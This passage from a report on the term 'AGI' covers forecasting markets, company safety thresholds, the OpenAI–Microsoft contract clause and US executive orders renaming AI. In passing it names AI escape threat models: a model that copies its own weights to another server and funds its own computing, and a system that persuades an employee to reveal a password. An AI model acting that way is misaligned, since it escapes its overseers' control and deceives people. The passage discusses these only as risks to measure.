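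The same figures are the main argument against the term. When a system's abilities are this uneven, it will reach the parts of a broad target at different times, and a single date may match none of them. Consider a forecaster who expects AI to do all programming by 2028, all office work by 2032 and all physical work by 2045. If she averages these dates, she will predict AGI for 2035, a year in which she expects none of the three to happen. Her three dates would be more useful to a programmer, an accountant and a plumber deciding whether to retrain.

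The case for using the term "AGI" is stronger than the case against it in existing forecasts, but weaker in new ones. It makes sense to keep the existing questions open with their criteria unchanged and to ask new questions about particular abilities, as long as forecasters publish the list of abilities before they know which ones AI will reach first.

### Comparing the wrong dates, and easing the criteria

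In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one user says the large gap between Manifold and Metaculus seems to have closed, because "both say 2030 (with different definitions though)". The different definitions undermine this conclusion. If one is harder to meet than the other, forecasters who agreed about progress would give different dates, so when both groups give 2030, the group forecasting the harder target must be more optimistic.

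Even when two forecasts use identical criteria, readers need to check whether each one reports a mean or a median. Manifold's copy of the question about general AI showed an expected date of 2036, while the Metaculus median was 2030. The Manifold market had only 23 traders, and the two figures may be from different times, but an expected date is also a mean, and a few very late possibilities can pull it far beyond the median. If someone gives a 60% chance of 2029 and a 40% chance of 2060, the median is 2029 and the mean is 2041.

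Adding medians can also mislead. The median Metaculus forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence is about 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a general AI system that can assemble a model car. Some forecasters may expect superintelligence to arrive before AI can do that kind of manual work. But only 357 people answered the question about the gap, and adding medians does not generally give the median of the total.

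People are more tempted to relax a criterion when a system comes close to meeting the rest. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve as yes if a system had met the Metaculus criteria and "industry experts" agreed. One trader bet on no because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because he considered industry experts biased. Both were right to consider how the question would be resolved and not just its title. Because a single system must meet all the criteria, it isn't enough that GPT-4.5 has passed a Turing test, other models have won olympiad medals, and Astra has learned dozens of unfamiliar games. Astra's games, which come from ARC-AGI-3, also don't require the player to act in real time, as Montezuma's Revenge does.

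Strict criteria can still fail to capture what a question was meant to measure. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the first system that meets the criteria for general AI "AGI". It had only seven traders, who put the chance that he won't at 76%. If he dislikes the result, he can say that the criteria were badly chosen and write better ones for the next question. Changing how the existing question resolves would make every forecast on it worthless, including correct ones by people who had read the criteria.

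## Using the term in safety discussion, contracts and law

Forecasters can use several definitions of AGI at once, as long as each question has its own criteria. Governments and companies have less freedom because they have to decide whether to pass a law, restrict a model or make a payment. Some have tried to base these decisions on the term "AGI", but most have ended up using something more specific.

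### Announcing AGI as a warning

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* asked why it was important to say that AGI had arrived. The post's author replied that it might wake people up and get them to act to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He thought the main thing most people could do was press their governments to act. In his view, this would work only if concern was widespread and everyone knew it was, so enough credible people had to say openly that the technology was real. He also thought it was a good time to coordinate a pause in developing more capable models.

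The commenter shared part of this aim. He wanted to tell people who had dismissed AI that whatever they were waiting for had clearly happened by now. But he preferred to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. That progress is alarming whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived, tries a model and sees it do badly outside programming may be underwhelmed and ignore the next warning. The commenter compared this to the boy who cried wolf.

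Todd has a related worry, and calls the claim that we already have AGI "rhetorically deflationary". If people hear that AGI arrived in 2026 but still have to go to work, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Todd expects much greater upheaval from systems that meet the more demanding definitions, and he wants people to be warned about it.

Other readers objected to the alarm itself. One said that he and a friend had both withdrawn from LessWrong because the constant reminders of danger were bad for their mental health. He thought everyone on the site already knew it was time to panic, so another such post added fear without raising awareness. A newcomer who doesn't work in the field had received the post from a worried friend and asked what people like them should do. The author promised suggestions in a follow-up.

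These anecdotes support both sides. The post prompted an outsider to open an account and ask what to do, which is roughly what its author hoped for, but it also convinced a regular reader that such posts do harm. A few comments can't show which effect would be larger among the general public. The commenter's alternative, stating what models could do last year and what they can do now, has an advantage in either case, because such a statement stays true however people define AGI.

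The label can also draw attention away from harms that don't require general ability. A criminal can imitate a grandson's voice to ask for money using a model that only generates speech. An official who waits to act until AI is shown to be general may wait years for an answer that has no bearing on this fraud.

### Thresholds for particular capabilities

In their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly avoid the question of generality. They list dangerous capabilities and set a level for each at which they must add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could create new ways. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and during development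 as well if the model is "Critical".

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model needs no other ability to qualify, and one that couldn't find a flaw in a program would not qualify even if it equalled the median professional in every office job.

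GPT-6 Astra shows how far apart these standards can be. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed it at that level, a first for an OpenAI model. Yet Astra got more than half of AutomationBench's business tasks wrong or left them unfinished. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

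A law that took effect only once a company had built AGI might not have covered Astra. The model isn't AGI under OpenAI's own charter, and under several other definitions nobody can tell whether it is. Anyone who waits for generality before acting will therefore act too late for at least one kind of serious harm, cyberattacks. It isn't surprising that the ability to attack computers came before generality. An attack either works or doesn't, so a model can practise with the same quick feedback it gets on code, which most office work doesn't provide.

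The two kinds of judgement also treat uncertainty differently. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was a reason to take precautions before the company had shown that Astra had reached it, because acting too late may cause damage that can't be undone, while acting too early loses some time. Evidence of the same quality about AGI would only leave the question open, since there is no similar reason to lean towards calling Astra "AGI".

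Thresholds also have weaknesses. OpenAI both wrote the definition of Critical and decided that Astra met it, and a company with more to lose might have decided otherwise. A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated. A general system could cause harm by combining moderate abilities without reaching the threshold for any of them. For example, it could find a minor flaw, persuade an employee to reveal a password and rent a server.

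A commenter on *AGI is Here* suggests a threshold for one such combination. A model would meet it if it could copy its own weights to another server and earn enough money, legally or not, to pay for its computing. The commenter thought models were not close to this in February, mainly because they were weak at long tasks. That weakness gives people some protection against this danger, but much less against an attack that takes an afternoon.

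President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments apply without anyone having to establish that a model is superintelligent. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the companies promise internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls. The accord is voluntary, but the firm warns that a company that breaks such a public promise could face legal action for deceptive practices.

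### AGI as a research goal and as a milestone

Some critics argue that researchers shouldn't aim for AGI at all. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps. Researchers believe they share a goal because they use the same word. The vagueness of the goal makes bad science worse, because almost any result can count as progress. People treat the choice of goal as purely technical, although it depends on values. A goal can become dominant because of money or luck instead of merit. Developers use the word "general" to put off decisions about what a system is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". And people outside the field have little say in these choices. The paper recommends more specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

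Generality debt is the most concrete of these traps. A hospital that orders a program to read chest X-rays has to say how many missed tumours it will accept. A company that builds a general-purpose assistant can leave the hospital to set that limit, and the hospital may assume the company has already set it.

The objection about vagueness is weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which has ten domains and a published scoring rule, though their list still reflects what a small group considered important. There is also a reason to keep general systems as one goal among several, which the paper's call for variety allows. Language models turned out to be useful for many tasks that nobody had specified in advance, and a field that pursued only specific goals might have taken longer to find this out.

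In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, criticise the idea that reaching AGI would be a decisive moment. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate military significance. A new AI model has large economic effects only after companies have built products around it and reorganised their work, which can take decades. So if people define AGI by what a system can do, they can't predict much from its arrival, and if they define it by its economic effects, they can't recognise it until long afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. How much damage a system can do depends partly on what people allow it to control, and policymakers can limit that without deciding whether the system is AGI.

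Todd gives a reason why a threshold could matter after all. An AI whose abilities are narrower than a person's remains a tool that makes people more productive, but one that could do almost everything people do would be more like adding workers. Economic growth stayed steady at about 2% a year as electricity, computers and the internet spread. An AI that could also do scientific research, including research on AI, might speed it up.

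Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is least convincing for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day it is ready. The company still has to wait for experiments to run and new chips to arrive, so the change might not be sudden even there. If research is what matters most, the event to watch for is the automation of research, which could come before general ability. Todd recommends naming that event directly for this reason, so his argument supports using milestones more than it supports using the term "AGI".

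Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that machines will match people across the board at any one time. By Todd's account, she expects AI to stay extremely jagged long into the period in which it transforms society, so systems could have enormous effects without ever seeming very human. One commenter on *AGI is Here* argues that the term allows no exceptions because AGI means the opposite of narrow AI, and that a system is narrow if a typical person can do even one computer task that it can't. Another replies that a few unimportant exceptions would always remain and that people would be tempted to ignore them.

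If Toner is right, a system could replace most of the world's office workers and, oddly, still count as narrow under the strict rule because it kept losing track of whose turn it was in a card game. A third commenter compares asking whether AGI is here to asking which way one's house is, which is a sensible question from across the city but not from the front garden.

LeCun rejects generality as an aim. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he, Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv argue that people are not general either. People are good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and they tend not to notice the many things they do badly. The paper proposes aiming instead for an intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability.

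Demis Hassabis had already answered LeCun's view of human intelligence when the two argued on X in December 2025. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that no finite mind can be good at everything, but he pointed out that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for neither. His distinction is sound, and it supports the ordinary practice of calling human intelligence "general". It is a weaker objection to the paper's proposal, because a system that could quickly learn any important task would be general in Hassabis's sense too. Hassabis and LeCun disagree more about how to build such a system and what to call it than about whether it would be worth having.

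Specialisation would not make AI safe, since a model that did nothing except break into computers could still reach OpenAI's Critical level.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft could have lost a great deal of money if OpenAI had declared that it had attained AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI later explained that its non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. The purpose was to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a board whose duty was to humanity instead of to investors.

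The arrangement was flawed because one party could end the other's rights by declaring that it had met the charter's loosely worded standard. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test. Under this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could earn its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

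Such a test is far easier to apply than the charter, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might pass it, and a system that could do every job in the world would fail if competitors sold equivalent systems so cheaply that nobody made a profit.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2025 that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration, so he had a reason to prefer a demanding standard, but that doesn't make his objection to companies certifying themselves less reasonable.

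On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms that took the final decision away from OpenAI.

| Version | Who decides | What a finding of AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreements, from 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system |
| Financial test, reported in December 2024 | A profit threshold of about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft loses access to confidential research methods |
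| 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the October terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not the panel found that AGI had arrived. Its access to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. Much of what had depended on the definition of AGI under the old clause now depended on dates, which are far harder to dispute.

Appointing a panel settled who would decide, but the announcement didn't include a definition of AGI for the panel to use. The experts would have had to work out the details themselves, knowing that each choice could move billions of dollars from one company to the other, so both companies would have had strong reason to hire their own experts.

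The companies replaced these terms in 2026, so no payment depended on the statement by OpenAI's president, Brockman, at the Astra launch that AGI had arrived for him personally. If he had said this a year earlier, someone would almost certainly have asked whether the company was about to call in the panel.

### Two orders about "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. It doesn't mention AGI. The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 October.

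Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with a term that specialists already use in a fixed sense. In AI research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. The order instead applies the term to whatever an existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough that the executive branch's use of the term now covers spam filters.

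The order's stated reasons for the new name don't match its definition. In the first section, Trump justifies the name by the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", which he says do much more than imitate human intelligence. The definition two sections later also covers systems that have none of those capabilities. This definition may be temporary, because the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities in the first section, and to assess whether that definition should change or replace the existing definition of AI.

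The deadline was 28 November, and no proposed definition seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only had to send the proposal to the president, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the order leaves open whether anyone else will see it.

The order has little legal effect for now. It changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties, as Arnold & Porter explains. Agencies also don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, has announced that it is updating its vocabulary. A new statutory definition could matter much more, but only Congress can adopt one. For example, if a law requires agencies to report on their use of AI and relies on the present definition, it probably covers a program that sorts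 benefit claims. If Congress replaced that definition with one that fits only frontier systems, the agency could stop reporting on the program, even though it would still make the same mistakes.

Trump has gone further in public than in the order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day the definition was due, he complained that a Fox News presenter kept using the old term. He added that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию*, which draws on Bloomberg, explains that the SEC could issue guidance to its staff and review company reports,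 but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and a cost analysis. Companies might then sue, because forcing them to use a particular word could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

A securities regulator enforces this term, yet under the order's definition a company with a program that recommends films could correctly tell investors it had built superintelligence. Such a claim would normally risk an accusation of misleading investors.

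The change has more to do with public opinion than with accuracy. On the morning of the order, Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving the technology's reputation, at a time when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

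The LessWrong post expresses the hope that an impressive name would alarm people, while Trump hopes that an even more impressive one will win them over. At least one of these expectations about the public's reaction is probably wrong. The new usage also makes one kind of warning harder to give. A federal scientist who wants to tell Congress that a company is close to building superintelligence, in the research sense, now has to explain that she doesn't mean ordinary software such as a spam filter.

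California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an opposite order on 30 September. It requires the state agencies under his authority to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" whatever the federal government calls the technology, unless the law requires otherwise. The text is in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. Newsom grants in the preamble that terminology can matter, but argues that a new name can't hide a failure to deal with well-documented safety and security risks. His order adds no safety measures either, though he told reporters the same day that California had to do much more in the absence of federal leadership.

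Neither order creates a right that anyone can enforce in court. If a company sells the same program to both governments, a federal request for bids may call it Super Intelligence and a Californian one may call it artificial intelligence. As long as both terms have the same definition, the difference is only a nuisance. If Congress adopts a new definition and California keeps the old one, the company may have to check under each definition whether the law applies to its program.
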